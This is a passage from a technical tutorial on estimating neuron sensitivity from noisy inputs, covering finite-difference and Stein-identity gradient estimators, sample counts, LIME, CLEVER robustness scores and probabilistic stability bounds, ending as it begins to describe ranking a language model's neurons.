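The noise added to the input, σu, has mean zero, so its covariance with the activation is σE[a(x + σu)u]. The smoothed gradient is this covariance divided by σ², so it can be estimated without computing a derivative. Its component i is positive if the activation tends to be higher when the noise raises input coordinate i.

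The formula also works for neurons that backpropagation can't handle. Take a neuron that outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise, at x = −0.1 with σ = 0.1. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so averaging backpropagated gradients gives zero. But the average activation over the noisy copies does rise with x, and E[a(x + σu)u]/σ gives its slope correctly as 2.42. *Optimizing Simulations with Noise-Tolerant Structured Exploration* (2018) justifies its use of random perturbations on non-differentiable simulations in this way. (Integration by parts fails at a jump, but differentiating the average activation directly leads to the same formula.)

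### Three estimators

The simplest estimator replaces the expectation with an average over n noisy copies:

one-point estimate = (1/n) Σ a(x + σuᵢ)uᵢ/σ

Its weakness is that most of a(x + σuᵢ) is usually the clean activation a(x), which carries no information about the slope. Multiplied by random noise and divided by σ, this constant adds a(x)²d/(nσ²) to the variance. Subtracting it first doesn't change the expected value, because uᵢ averages zero:

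forward difference = (1/n) Σ [a(x + σuᵢ) − a(x)]uᵢ/σ

For a linear neuron with an activation of 1 and a gradient of length 1, this subtraction cuts the variance by a factor of about 100 at σ = 0.1, and it requires one extra forward pass in total.

The third estimator uses the antithetic pairs from the last section:

central difference = (1/n) Σ [a(x + σuᵢ) − a(x − σuᵢ)]uᵢ/(2σ)

All three equal the smoothed gradient in expectation. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) describes random finite differences as sample averages that approximate the gradient of a smoothed function.

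We can compare the estimators on the five draws from the first ReLU example, where x = 0.1 and σ = 0.1. The third draw, u = −1.4, lowered the activation by 0.1, so it contributes (−0.1/0.1) × (−1.4) = 1.4 to the forward difference. The other four contribute 0.09, 0.36, 1.21 and 0.04, and the average of all five is 0.62. The same draws give a one-point estimate of 0.54 and a central difference of 0.67. The average of the backpropagated gradients was 0.8, closer to the true smoothed gradient of 0.841.

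The choice between forward and central differences depends on curvature. For a linear neuron, both members of a pair give the same information, so central differences waste half the runs. With many inputs, though, even slight curvature can make the forward difference much noisier. Suppose d = 4,096, the gradient has length 1 and the second derivative is 0.01 along every coordinate. At σ = 0.15, all the noisy copies lie about 9.6 units from x, and the curvature raises the activation of each by about 0.46. This shared shift acts like the constant in the one-point estimate and makes the variance about ten times as large. The central difference cancels the shift. Subtracting the average activation of the noisy copies instead of a(x) also corrects for it and takes no extra runs.

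In *One Forward Is Enough for Neural Network Training via Likelihood Ratio Method*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the one-point idea to train several kinds of network, including spiking ones. They add noise inside the network and multiply the resulting loss by that noise to estimate the gradient for the weights. They warn that when the noise has very many coordinates, its correlation with the loss becomes too weak to detect. Their remedies include using antithetic pairs and adding noise to one layer at a time so that each estimate involves fewer coordinates.

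### The size is cheap, the direction is expensive

We can calculate how quickly the correlation weakens. For a linear neuron with gradient g, one noisy copy contributes (g·u)u to the forward difference. Split u into its component z along g and the remaining d − 1 components, which are perpendicular to g. The squared length of the contribution is then ‖g‖²z²(z² + squared length of the rest). The average of z⁴ is 3, the average of z² is 1, and the rest has an average squared length of d − 1, so the total averages (d + 2)‖g‖². Subtracting the squared length of the expected value, ‖g‖², and dividing by n gives

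variance of the forward difference = (d + 1)‖g‖²/n

The squared relative error, (d + 1)/n, doesn't depend on the radius σ, so changing σ can't reduce it. Estimating the gradient with a relative error of 10% requires (d + 1)/n = 0.01. That takes about 410,000 samples when d = 4,096, and about 15 million for the photograph with 150,528 values.

The length of the gradient is far easier to estimate than its d components, because the length is a single unknown and each run gives only one number per neuron, the change along one random direction. A linear neuron's mean absolute response is 0.80σ‖g‖, so dividing the measured mean by 0.80σ gives an estimate of ‖g‖. The relative standard error is 0.76/√n, as in the last section, so about 60 samples give a 10% error, regardless of the number of inputs.

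With too few samples, the estimated gradient is mostly noise. At d = 4,096 and n = 100, it is typically about 6.5 times as long as the true gradient, and the cosine of the angle between them is only about 0.15. Dbouk and colleagues derive the same effect coordinate by coordinate for central differences with q random directions. The expected square of entry k is approximately

gₖ² + (‖g‖² + gₖ²)/q

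When q is much smaller than the number of coordinates, the term ‖g‖²/q usually dominates. This term is the same for every coordinate, so the estimate's entries are roughly equal in size, whatever the true gradient is. In experiments on quadratic functions with more and more parameters, the running averages of the squared entries all collapsed to ‖g‖²/q. Dbouk and colleagues concluded that choosing a separate step size for each weight is pointless in this kind of fine-tuning, and their method tracks a single number instead.

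Gradients dominated by a few coordinates are an exception. If one coordinate has gₖ = 0.5‖g‖, the standard error of its estimate with 100 samples is about 0.11‖g‖. Noise alone will make the largest of the 4,095 other estimates about 0.37‖g‖, so the important coordinate would usually stand out, though one with gₖ = 0.1‖g‖ would not.

A researcher who doesn't need the full gradient can use fewer runs. Measuring the slope along one chosen direction takes two. If they divide a photograph into 20 regions and want to know only how the activation changes when each region brightens, there are effectively 20 inputs. Estimating those slopes with a 10% error takes about 2,100 random samples, while brightening the regions one at a time would take only 21 runs.

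### When the activations contain errors

So far, we have assumed that activations are exact. In practice, they may be noisy because the network uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons on each run, or because a service adds randomness. Dividing by σ then magnifies this noise, which creates a trade-off between bias and variance that did not arise with backpropagated gradients.

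Suppose a researcher wants the point slope a′(x) along one direction, and each activation has an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation τ. They run the network at x + σ and x − σ, divide the difference by 2σ, and repeat this n times. By a Taylor expansion, without the errors this ratio would be

[a(x + σ) − a(x − σ)]/(2σ) = a′(x) + σ²a‴(x)/6 + …

so the squared bias is approximately σ⁴a‴(x)²/36. The difference between two readings has an error variance of 2τ². Dividing by (2σ)² and by n gives

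mean squared error ≈ σ⁴a‴(x)²/36 + τ²/(2nσ²)

The first term grows with σ and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives the best radius:

σ* = (3τ/(|a‴(x)|√n))^(1/3)

The optimal radius σ* shrinks as n^(−1/6), so halving it is worthwhile only with 64 times as many samples. At σ*, the variance is twice the squared bias, and substituting σ* into the formula shows that the mean squared error falls as n^(−2/3). The typical error therefore falls as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many samples instead of the usual four.

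For a worked example, take a sigmoid neuron with a weighted sum of 0. Its slope is 0.25 and its third derivative is −0.125. With τ = 0.05 and n = 100, the best radius is (3 × 0.05/(0.125 × 10))^(1/3) = 0.12^(1/3) = 0.49. The table gives the exact bias at several radii:

| σ | Bias | Standard error | Typical error as a share of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0002 | 0.035 | 14% |
| 0.5 | −0.0051 | 0.0071 | 3.5% |
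| 1 | −0.019 | 0.0035 | 7.7% |
| 2 | −0.060 | 0.0018 | 24% |

Raising the sample count to 6,400 lowers the best radius to 0.25 and the typical error at that radius to 0.9%. If the researcher keeps σ at 0.5, the error falls only to 2.1%, because nearly all the remaining error is bias.

The powers of n and σ are the same for random directions. The errors add dτ²/(2nσ²) to the variance of the central difference, and the squared bias comes from the leading term of the earlier expansion, (σ²/2)∇Δa(x). The mean squared error also includes the term (d + 1)‖g‖²/n, which doesn't depend on σ. With many inputs and small errors, this term can be so large that tuning σ makes little difference.

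There is no trade-off if the target is the smoothed gradient at a particular σ. The target then fixes the radius, and the only way to reduce the error is to take more samples.

The rate of n to the power −2/3 is well known in simulation research, where analysts estimate how a simulated system responds to its settings. *Minimax Efficient Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators Using Black-Box Function Evaluations* (2020) shows that, for a suitable class of functions, central differences have nearly the best worst-case error, even compared with estimators that combine the readings in more complicated ways. A different formula is therefore unlikely to help much unless the researcher knows more about the neuron.

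It is easy to shrink the radius at the right rate but hard to find the right starting value, which depends on τ and a‴(x). *Near-Oracle Robustification of Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators via Cheap Pilot Calibration* (2026) emphasizes this difference and warns that an arbitrary constant may work well on some problems and badly on others. By the formula for the mean squared error, a radius twice as large as σ* makes the error 5.5 times as large, while a radius half as large makes it 2.7 times as large. If in doubt, it is therefore safer to choose a radius that is slightly too small. Because the radius is proportional to the cube root of τ/|a‴(x)|, a guess of this ratio that is wrong by a factor of eight changes the radius by only a factor of two.

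Unlike dropout noise, rounding error is usually the same each time the researcher runs the same input, so repeating a fixed step doesn't average it out. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. An activation near 1 with a slope of 0.25 changes by only 0.0025 when the input moves by 0.01, so the recorded change will often be exactly zero. Using a new random direction for each step makes the rounding errors behave more like independent ones, but a change well below the spacing may still go unrecorded.

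When errors don't average out, the formula no longer includes the sample count. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) sets the radius for central differences to the cube root of 3σ_f/M, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the error and M is a bound on the third derivative. This is the formula for σ* with n = 1. The paper uses a separate radius for each coordinate, since a neuron's activation may curve more along some coordinates than others.

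### Random directions or one coordinate at a time?

For a linear neuron, estimating the gradient to within 10% takes about 100 times as many runs with random directions as with changing each coordinate in turn. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao et al., 2021) examines whether this disadvantage persists for curved functions and inexact readings. It derives how many samples and what radius each method needs to keep the error of the estimated gradient below a fraction θ of the true gradient's length, assuming that no reading is wrong by more than ε.

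Coordinate differences need one direction per input. The best radius is 2√(ε/L) for forward differences, where L limits how fast the gradient changes, and (3ε/M)^(1/3) for central differences, where M limits how fast the second derivatives change. (The paper's summary tables have 6 instead of 3, which would make the radius 26% larger, but its derivation gives 3.) If the gradient's length is below 2√(dLε)/θ, forward differences can't guarantee the desired accuracy at any radius.

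For Gaussian forward differences, Berahas and colleagues prove that

n ≥ 36d/(δθ²) + (3d + 24)/(16δ)

samples are enough for the error to stay within the limit with probability 1 − δ. With d = 4,096, θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 295 million. They suspect that the dependence on δ is too pessimistic, because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which is crude for small probabilities. They also prove that a linear function needs more than (1 − 2√δ)(d + 1)/θ² samples, or about 226,000 in this case. The truth is much closer to this lower limit. The distribution of the error for a linear neuron implies that about 425,000 samples are enough.

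Their simulation of a linear function with 32 inputs also fits the variance formula, which predicts a typical relative error of √(33/128), or about 51%, for 128 samples. The simulated error was less than half the gradient's length in about half of the runs.

They then tested the methods at 5,330 points on 69 standard test functions. The table shows the share of estimates whose error was less than half the gradient's length. The first column of results is for exact readings with a radius of 0.00001. The other columns are for readings with errors of up to 0.0001, with the radius shown in each heading.

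| Method | Runs | Exact | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, forward | d + 1 | 95% | 12% | 42% | 59% | 31% |
| Coordinates, central | 2d | 99% | 63% | 91% | 81% | 46% |
| Gaussian, forward | 8d + 1 | 84% | 14% | 46% | 63% | 37% |
| Gaussian, central | 16d | 87% | 53% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| Sphere, central | 16d | 97% | 64% | 91% | 86% | 54% |

With exact readings, coordinate differences did better than Gaussian directions, even though the Gaussian directions used about eight times as many runs. With errors in the readings, every method did best at a middle radius, as expected from the trade-off. The random methods were slightly ahead at the smallest radius, where averaging over more readings helps, but they also used more runs. With the same 16d runs, a researcher could repeat the central coordinate differences eight times and average the results, which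 would help if the errors are independent.

The last row uses random directions of fixed length. For a linear function, this lowers the variance from (d + 1)‖g‖²/n to (d − 1)‖g‖²/n, which helps when there are only a few inputs. *Zeroth order optimization with orthogonal random directions* (2021) favours fixed lengths because a Gaussian direction can be very long, which makes the step much larger than intended. With thousands of inputs the choice hardly matters, because all Gaussian vectors have nearly the same length.

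Making the random directions perpendicular to one another helps more. For a linear neuron and n such directions of fixed length, the relative squared error is (d − n)/n, which reaches zero when n = d. With independent Gaussian directions, the error is still about 1 when n = d. When n is much smaller than d, the two methods have nearly the same error, because independent directions in a high-dimensional space are already close to perpendicular.

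Random directions are better regarded in optimization. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) reports that a method that randomly perturbs all coordinates together can, under reasonable assumptions, match finite differences with d times fewer samples. An optimizer takes thousands of steps, so errors in individual gradients can average out. Berahas and colleagues argue that a method with one random direction per step must take steps that are d times smaller, which cancels the saving. But they also report that coordinate differences got stuck in some reinforcement learning tasks where random directions did not. Whichever view of optimization is right, the argument for random directions doesn't carry over to measuring one neuron at one input, because there are no later steps to correct the error.

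Their comparison only targets the point gradient, which is an important limit for sensitivity research. Coordinate differences only use inputs along the axes, so a researcher who wants the smoothed gradient at a large radius still needs random noise. For example, for the earlier neuron x₁ + 5 max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.1) with both inputs at zero and σ = 0.15, central coordinate differences give (1.83, −0.83), whereas the smoothed gradient is (2.59, −1.59).

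### Fitting a line to the activations

LIME, a popular method for explaining predictions, also uses only a model's outputs. It perturbs an input many times, records the outputs, and fits a simple, often linear, model to them. The fitted slopes are the explanation. C-LIME, the line-fitting method mentioned in the last section, is a version of LIME for continuous inputs. It perturbs the input with Gaussian noise, weights all noisy copies equally, and drops the step that limits the explanation to a few features.

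With Stein's identity, there is a short proof of the result in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that these slopes converge to the smoothed gradient. C-LIME looks for an intercept b and slopes w that minimize

E[(a(x + σu) − b − σw·u)²]

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero, so E[(a(x + σu) − b − σw·u)u] = 0. The term with b vanishes because u has mean zero, and E[(w·u)u] equals w, which leaves the smoothed gradient, w = E[a(x + σu)u]/σ. The paper's theorem also covers noise whose coordinates are correlated and have different variances. The shared limit is then the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix times the covariance of the input and the output.

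The two methods can still give very different estimates from a finite sample. On the five ReLU draws, the fitted slope is 0.85, much closer to the true 0.841 than the forward difference of 0.62. Fitting a line adjusts for the noise values that happened to come up, while the forward difference relies on their squares averaging 1. If a neuron is linear and its activations contain no error, a fit recovers the gradient exactly from d + 1 noisy copies. With fewer copies, many sets of slopes fit equally well, so the researcher has to add an assumption, for example that only a few inputs matter.

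This helps to explain why C-LIME and SmoothGrad needed only about 100 samples to agree in the experiments described earlier. With 15 inputs and 100 samples, the forward difference would have a relative error of about 40% even for a linear function, but a fitted line has only 16 unknowns to estimate from 100 readings. Each network in those experiments had only two layers of 10 units, so the results don't show that 100 samples would be enough for a large model. At the same ratio of samples to inputs, 4,096 inputs would need about 27,000 samples.

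The paper also gives a sample bound for C-LIME. For outputs between −1 and 1, an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ requires, for some constant C,

n ≥ C d ln(d/δ)/m²

where m is the smallest of εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖ and 1/σ². At small radii, the second of these is usually the smallest, so the requirement grows as 1/σ⁶. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 would then require a million times as many samples.

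In the earlier results on the company data, by contrast, smaller radii needed fewer samples. The paper acknowledges the conflict and suggests that its worst-case analysis may be the cause, in particular the bound on the inverse of a sampled covariance matrix. Part of the bound is clearly an artefact of the proof, which forces the fitted line through the origin. This makes the bound depend on how far x is from zero and become infinite at x = 0, although fitting a line is no harder there than anywhere else.

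But any bound that covers every function with outputs between −1 and 1 must require more samples as σ shrinks, because such a function may jump at x. The outputs on the two sides of the jump differ by the same amount however small σ is, so the scatter in the fitted slopes grows as 1/σ and the necessary sample count as 1/σ². The networks in the experiments were smooth, and so almost linear over a narrow neighbourhood, and their outputs were practically exact. The fit therefore had little scatter to average out.

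Errors in the activations would bring the experiments closer to the theory. With 15 inputs, 100 samples and an error of 0.01 in each activation, the fitted gradient has a standard error of about 0.004 at σ = 1 and 0.04 at σ = 0.1. The smaller radius therefore helps only while the network's curvature causes more scatter than the activation errors do.

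## Estimating the largest response and the chance of a stable result

The estimators so far all produce averages, but the worst-case response is the maximum change over all perturbations within a radius r. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw n random perturbations within that radius and report the largest change among them. This takes no more computation than averaging the changes, but the result can be far from the true maximum.

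### Why a sampled maximum is too low

The largest sampled change can't exceed the worst-case response. Taking more samples can raise this maximum but never lower it, so two researchers who use different sample counts will tend to report different sensitivities for the same neuron, even if their experiments are otherwise identical.

A linear neuron shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose the perturbations are random points on a sphere of radius r around x. The change in activation is r‖g‖t, where t is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient g. The worst case is r‖g‖, at t = 1. For a random direction in many dimensions, t behaves like z/√d, where z is a standard normal number. The table gives the median result for the photograph, where √d is 388:

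| Sample count | Largest \|z\| | Share of the worst case found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.83 | 0.47% |
| 50 | 2.46 | 0.63% |
| 1,000 | 3.39 | 0.87% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.96 | 1.3% |

Taking more samples barely helps, because the chance that one random direction reaches even half of the worst case is less than one in 10^9,400. With fewer inputs, the largest response among 50 samples is much closer to the worst case, typically about 60% of it with 15 inputs and over 99.9% with two.

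In the table, going from 10 samples to 50 raises the result by 34%. A researcher who has kept all 50 readings can still compare them with a 10-sample result by repeatedly picking 10 of the readings at random and averaging the maximum from each pick. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so for a linear neuron the sampled maximum grows without limit as n increases.

The sampled maximum isn't a good way to rank nearly linear neurons either. Both it and the mean absolute response are proportional to ‖g‖, but with 50 samples the maximum has a relative scatter of about 17%, compared with 11% for the mean.

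If the activations contain random errors, the sampled maximum can also be too high, because the largest reading is likely to include a large positive error. Measuring the response to the same perturbation again removes this bias.

### Searching with gradients

A single step along the gradient finds a linear neuron's worst case, but nonlinear neurons need a longer search. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input a short way in the direction that changes the activation fastest. If a step takes the input outside the ball of radius r, the method moves the input back to the nearest point in the ball before the next step.

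Guo and colleagues used this method when they compared image classifiers with the visual cortex of monkeys. For each artificial unit, they ran 100 searches of 250 steps from random starting points and kept the largest change. They searched separately for increases and decreases in activation. They began in a ball of twice the intended radius because this led to better perturbations.

Guo and colleagues had no gradients for the monkeys' neurons, so they trained a network to predict the recorded responses and searched for perturbations in that model. They then showed the perturbed images to the monkeys and used the new recordings to improve the model. At a radius of 1, which is less than the change from black to white in a single pixel, the measured responses grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days. The final responses were also much larger than those to Gaussian noise. The researchers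 think this explains why neuroscientists had underestimated the sensitivity of these neurons.

Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkeys' neurons, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. Guo and colleagues argue that further experiments could only strengthen the second result, because their figure for the monkeys is a lower limit. However, the figures for the networks are lower limits too, since a gradient search can miss the largest response. Their argument therefore works only if the searches came close to it, which is plausible with a hundred starts per unit but not proven.

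Gradient searches can also fail completely. Suppose a ReLU neuron takes the photograph directly as input, with weights of length 1 and a weighted sum of −1. A perturbation of length 3 can raise the sum to 2, so the worst-case response is 2. But 100 random starting points typically change the sum by at most 0.02, which leaves the neuron inactive and its gradient at zero. Every search would stall immediately and return a response of zero. Searching on the weighted sum before the ReLU avoids this and gives the right answer in one step.

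### Max-sensitivity of an explanation

Researchers also use sampled maxima to test explanations. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the max-sensitivity of an explanation Φ, such as a map of pixel slopes, as

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

They scale each map to length 1, allow every input value to change by up to r = 0.1, and take the largest difference among 50 random points. They say max-sensitivity "can be robustly estimated via Monte-Carlo sampling" because it is always finite if the explanation is bounded, whereas the explanation's steepest rate of change can be infinite in a ReLU network. This shows that the value is finite, but not that 50 samples come close to it.

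Whether they do depends on what the explanation is sensitive to. If it changes with the value of one pixel, 50 samples are plenty, because the largest change in that pixel is typically 99% of the permitted 0.1. But if it changes with the overall brightness of the photograph, sampling would miss nearly all of the effect. Brightening every value by 0.1 is permitted, but random changes largely cancel across 150,528 values, so the largest shift in average brightness among 50 samples is typically about 0.0004. For the handwritten digits in their experiments, which have only 784 pixels, the figure is 0.005, still a twentieth of the permitted shift.

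In one of Yeh and colleagues' comparisons on the digits, the plain gradient had a reported max-sensitivity of 0.86, and SmoothGrad reduced it to 0.23. Two maps of length 1 can't differ by more than 2, so the true value for the plain gradient is at most 2.3 times the reported one, while the true value for SmoothGrad could be up to 8.7 times the reported one. The experiment shows that SmoothGrad maps are steadier under random perturbations, but not how much steadier they are in the worst case. Yeh and colleagues also prove that smoothing can't raise max-sensitivity above its average over the points around x. This supports their conclusion for exact smoothing, although the proof doesn't cover maps rescaled to length 1.

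Later papers have changed the settings. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) keeps the radius of 0.1 and the 50 samples, but measures the largest difference at any single pixel. Bykov and colleagues use a radius of 0.2 and 10 samples. *FRInGe* (2026) uses a radius of 0.02 and 10 samples, and divides each difference by the length of the perturbation. These scores aren't comparable, even for the same network and explanation method. *FRInGe* warns that its score is a sampled approximation, not an exact worst-case bound.

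The sample counts are small partly because every sample requires computing a new explanation. Yeh and colleagues average 200 gradients for each SmoothGrad map, so 50 samples and the original image take 10,200 gradients. Sampling error in the SmoothGrad maps can also raise the maximum.

*DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, reports both the average and the maximum difference over the samples. The average is easier to interpret because more samples make it more precise without systematically raising it. An explanation that never changes would get a perfect score, as *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) notes, so Yeh and colleagues also report infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts changes in the output.

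There is little independent evidence on how well these scores work. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) says that an earlier comparison of two robustness measures had no clear results, and that researchers have no correct explanations to test the measures against.

### CLEVER: extrapolating to the maximum

Another approach is to estimate the maximum from the pattern of the largest sampled values. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use it in CLEVER, a robustness score for classifiers. Suppose that the predicted class leads a rival by 3 points, and that the gradient of this lead is never longer than L = 1.5 within a distance R of the image. No perturbation shorter than 3/1.5 = 2 can then close the gap. In general, the safe distance is

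safe distance = the smaller of lead/L and R

and the classifier's safe distance is the smallest over all rival classes.

The difficulty is finding L, the length of the longest gradient anywhere in the ball. CLEVER measures gradients at random points and applies extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. When a quantity has a finite upper limit, its sampled maxima often approximately follow a reverse Weibull distribution:

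P(sampled maximum ≤ y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a

Here a is the upper limit, b is the scale and c is the shape. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes how CLEVER fits this distribution and uses the estimate of a as L.

Weng and colleagues report that CLEVER scores agreed with the perturbation sizes that strong attacks needed on networks including ResNet and Inception-v3. Networks with either of two defences also scored better. This is reasonable evidence that CLEVER can compare ordinary networks, but no single score is a guarantee.

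Extrapolation can fail badly when the input has many dimensions. An example is the function a(x) = x₁²/2 in the ball around x = 0, for an input as large as the photograph. The length of its gradient is |x₁|, which reaches R at the edge of the ball, but the largest value among 1,000 random points is typically only 0.009R. In that range, the sampled lengths look like draws from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so they contain practically no information about the true maximum, R.

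Underestimating L makes the safe distance too large, which is a dangerous error in a security measure. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a step to the network that rounds each input value to one of 255 levels per unit. The rounding barely changes the network's predictions, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER would rate a fragile network as extremely robust.

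CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. This makes L finite, and the ramps can be so narrow that random points almost never land on them. He also stresses that a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the gradients have vanished.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER avoids saturation at the output by using raw class scores, and that its many random samples are likely to reach beyond a small region of misleading gradients. It accepts that non-differentiable steps such as rounding remain a concern. The reply doesn't address the saturated units inside the network that Goodfellow mentions, which using raw class scores doesn't prevent.

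*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software implementation, notes that the score can't exceed the radius R because the estimate of L might not hold outside the ball. If lead/L is 6 but R is 5, the score is 5, whatever the true safe distance is.

### Estimating a probability instead

A probability is an average of ones and zeros, so random sampling estimates it without bias. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use this in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* to test explanations that select the most important parts of an input. In their image experiments, they divide a photograph into 196 patches, and the explanation selects 49 of them. They blank out the other 147 and then restore up to r of those at random. The radius r is a number of patches, not a distance. The stability rate τ is the share of all such restorations that leave the predicted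 class unchanged.

Suppose they test n random additions. The observed share τ̂ is an average of n readings that are each 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|τ̂ − τ| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For this to be at most δ, the right-hand side must satisfy 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives −2nε² ≤ ln(δ/2), and therefore

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

With ε = δ = 0.1, this is 3.00/0.02, or 150 samples. The formula doesn't include the radius, the number of patches or the size of the network. It is also conservative, since the normal approximation gives only about 70 samples even at τ = 0.5, where the readings vary most.

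If none of the samples changes the prediction, fewer are needed to support a weaker statement. If the true stability rate were below 1 − ε, the chance of n unchanged predictions in a row would be less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

n ≥ ln δ/ln(1 − ε)

| Margin ε | Error probability δ | Samples to estimate the rate | Samples if no change is seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 150 | 22 |
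| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 | 299 |

Jin and colleagues describe the smaller count as certifying "hard stability", which means that no permitted addition changes the prediction. But their theorem only limits the share of additions that change it. Suppose that restoring one particular patch always changes the prediction, and r = 10. About 93% of the possible additions restore exactly ten patches, so the harmful patch appears in only about 7% of the samples. A run of 22 samples would miss it about one time in five. The certificate would still be correct, because it allows up to 10% of additions to change the prediction, even though restoring that one patch is enough to change it.

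There are about 10^15 ways to restore up to ten of the 147 patches. Ruling out even one harmful combination by random sampling with δ = 0.1 would require more than twice that many samples, so checking every combination once would take fewer evaluations.

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, obtain a guarantee that covers every addition of features up to a given radius. The guarantee is certain but applies to an altered classifier, whereas statements about the original classifier are only probabilistic. The altered classifier averages the original's predictions over copies of the input that keep each feature with probability λ. If the top class leads the next by a probability gap G, adding up to G/(2λ) features can't change the averaged prediction. Since G can't exceed 1, the largest possible radius at λ = 0.25 is 2 features.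 A smaller λ extends the radius but lowers the classifier's accuracy.

The sampling method works just as well for neurons. A researcher can choose a threshold t and estimate the probability that |a(x + σu) − a(x)| exceeds t. The same sample counts apply for any σ and any number of inputs.

### Rare changes and many neurons

The Hoeffding count assumes the worst possible scatter, which is wasteful when the result almost never changes. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, study how often a feature's contribution to a prediction keeps its sign under perturbation. Their variance-sensitive bound, based on Bernstein's inequality, states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

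|τ̂ − τ| ≤ √(2v ln(2/δ)/n) + 2 ln(2/δ)/(3n)

where v = τ(1 − τ) is the variance of one reading. With 150 samples, δ = 0.1 and τ = 0.99, the error is at most 0.033, compared with 0.10 from Hoeffding's inequality. To bring it down to 0.01 takes about 950 samples instead of 15,000. At τ = 0.5, however, the new bound is slightly worse, at 0.113 for 150 samples.

Opoku and Banahene acknowledge that v is unknown in practice because it depends on the rate the researcher wants to estimate. They suggest treating the bound as a theoretical guide or replacing v with a valid upper limit. An exact binomial confidence interval avoids the problem because it uses only the number of changes observed.

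Testing many neurons at once requires a further correction. With δ = 0.1, each estimate has up to a 10% chance of missing its margin, so as many as 1,000 of 10,000 neurons could do so on average. Opoku and Banahene prove a bound that covers p features together, by allowing each an error probability of only δ/p. The sample count becomes

n ≥ ln(2p/δ)/(2ε²)

For 10,000 neurons with ε = δ = 0.1, this is 611 samples instead of 150. When no change is seen, the number of samples needed rises from 22 to 110. The increase is modest because p appears only inside a logarithm. The neurons can share the same noisy copies, because the correction requires the copies to be independent but not the neurons' results.

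### Which question needs which measure

The same neuron can look stable under one approach and sensitive under the other. In the photograph example, noise with σ = 0.15 practically never crosses a threshold 1 unit away, but a perturbation only slightly longer than 1 unit would cross it if pointed straight at the threshold.

A probability is the right measure if the perturbations aren't chosen to affect the neuron, as with noise from a camera sensor. It is also useful for predicting whether a neuron would stay active if the experiment were repeated with fresh noise. The sampled noise has to resemble the real disturbance, because the result applies only to the distribution the researcher sampled from.

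The worst case matters if someone can choose the perturbation, for example to silence a neuron that an engineer uses to detect forbidden content. One successful perturbation is enough to show that an attacker can silence the neuron, and a gradient search is the best way to find one. Ruling out such an attack requires an upper limit on the neuron's change that holds throughout the ball. The engineer can calculate one by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can magnify a change, but Weng and colleagues note that this limit is often very loose.

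A sampled maximum is useful for questions about rare responses rather than the largest possible one. The largest of 299 independent responses has a 95% chance of reaching at least the 99th percentile of all responses to that noise. This follows from the formula used for the count of 299 in the table, and holds for any neuron, radius or number of inputs.

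## Ranking the neurons of a language model by their response to noise

Most of the neurons discussed so far have been small examples with known formulas. Qin and colleagues apply the mean absolute response to every neuron of a large language model at once. They also test how the result depends on the size of the noise and the number of noisy copies, so their study shows what such a test can and can't establish.

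### From noisy text to critical neurons

Qin and colleagues looked for "critical" neurons, a small set whose removal destroys a model's ability to use language. There are too many possible sets to test them all, so the researchers first ranked the neurons by how strongly they react to noise in the input, assuming that those that react more strongly are more likely to matter.

In the first stage, they embed a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, add Gaussian noise of strength α = 5 to the embeddings, and run the model on K = 100 noisy copies. (α and K correspond to σ and n above.) Each neuron's score is its mean absolute response. A neuron has a separate activation for each of the 30 tokens, and the paper's formula doesn't specify how to combine them into one score.

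In the second stage, they set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. After each step, they measure the model's perplexity on the text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely ones. They stop once the perplexity has risen at least tenfold.

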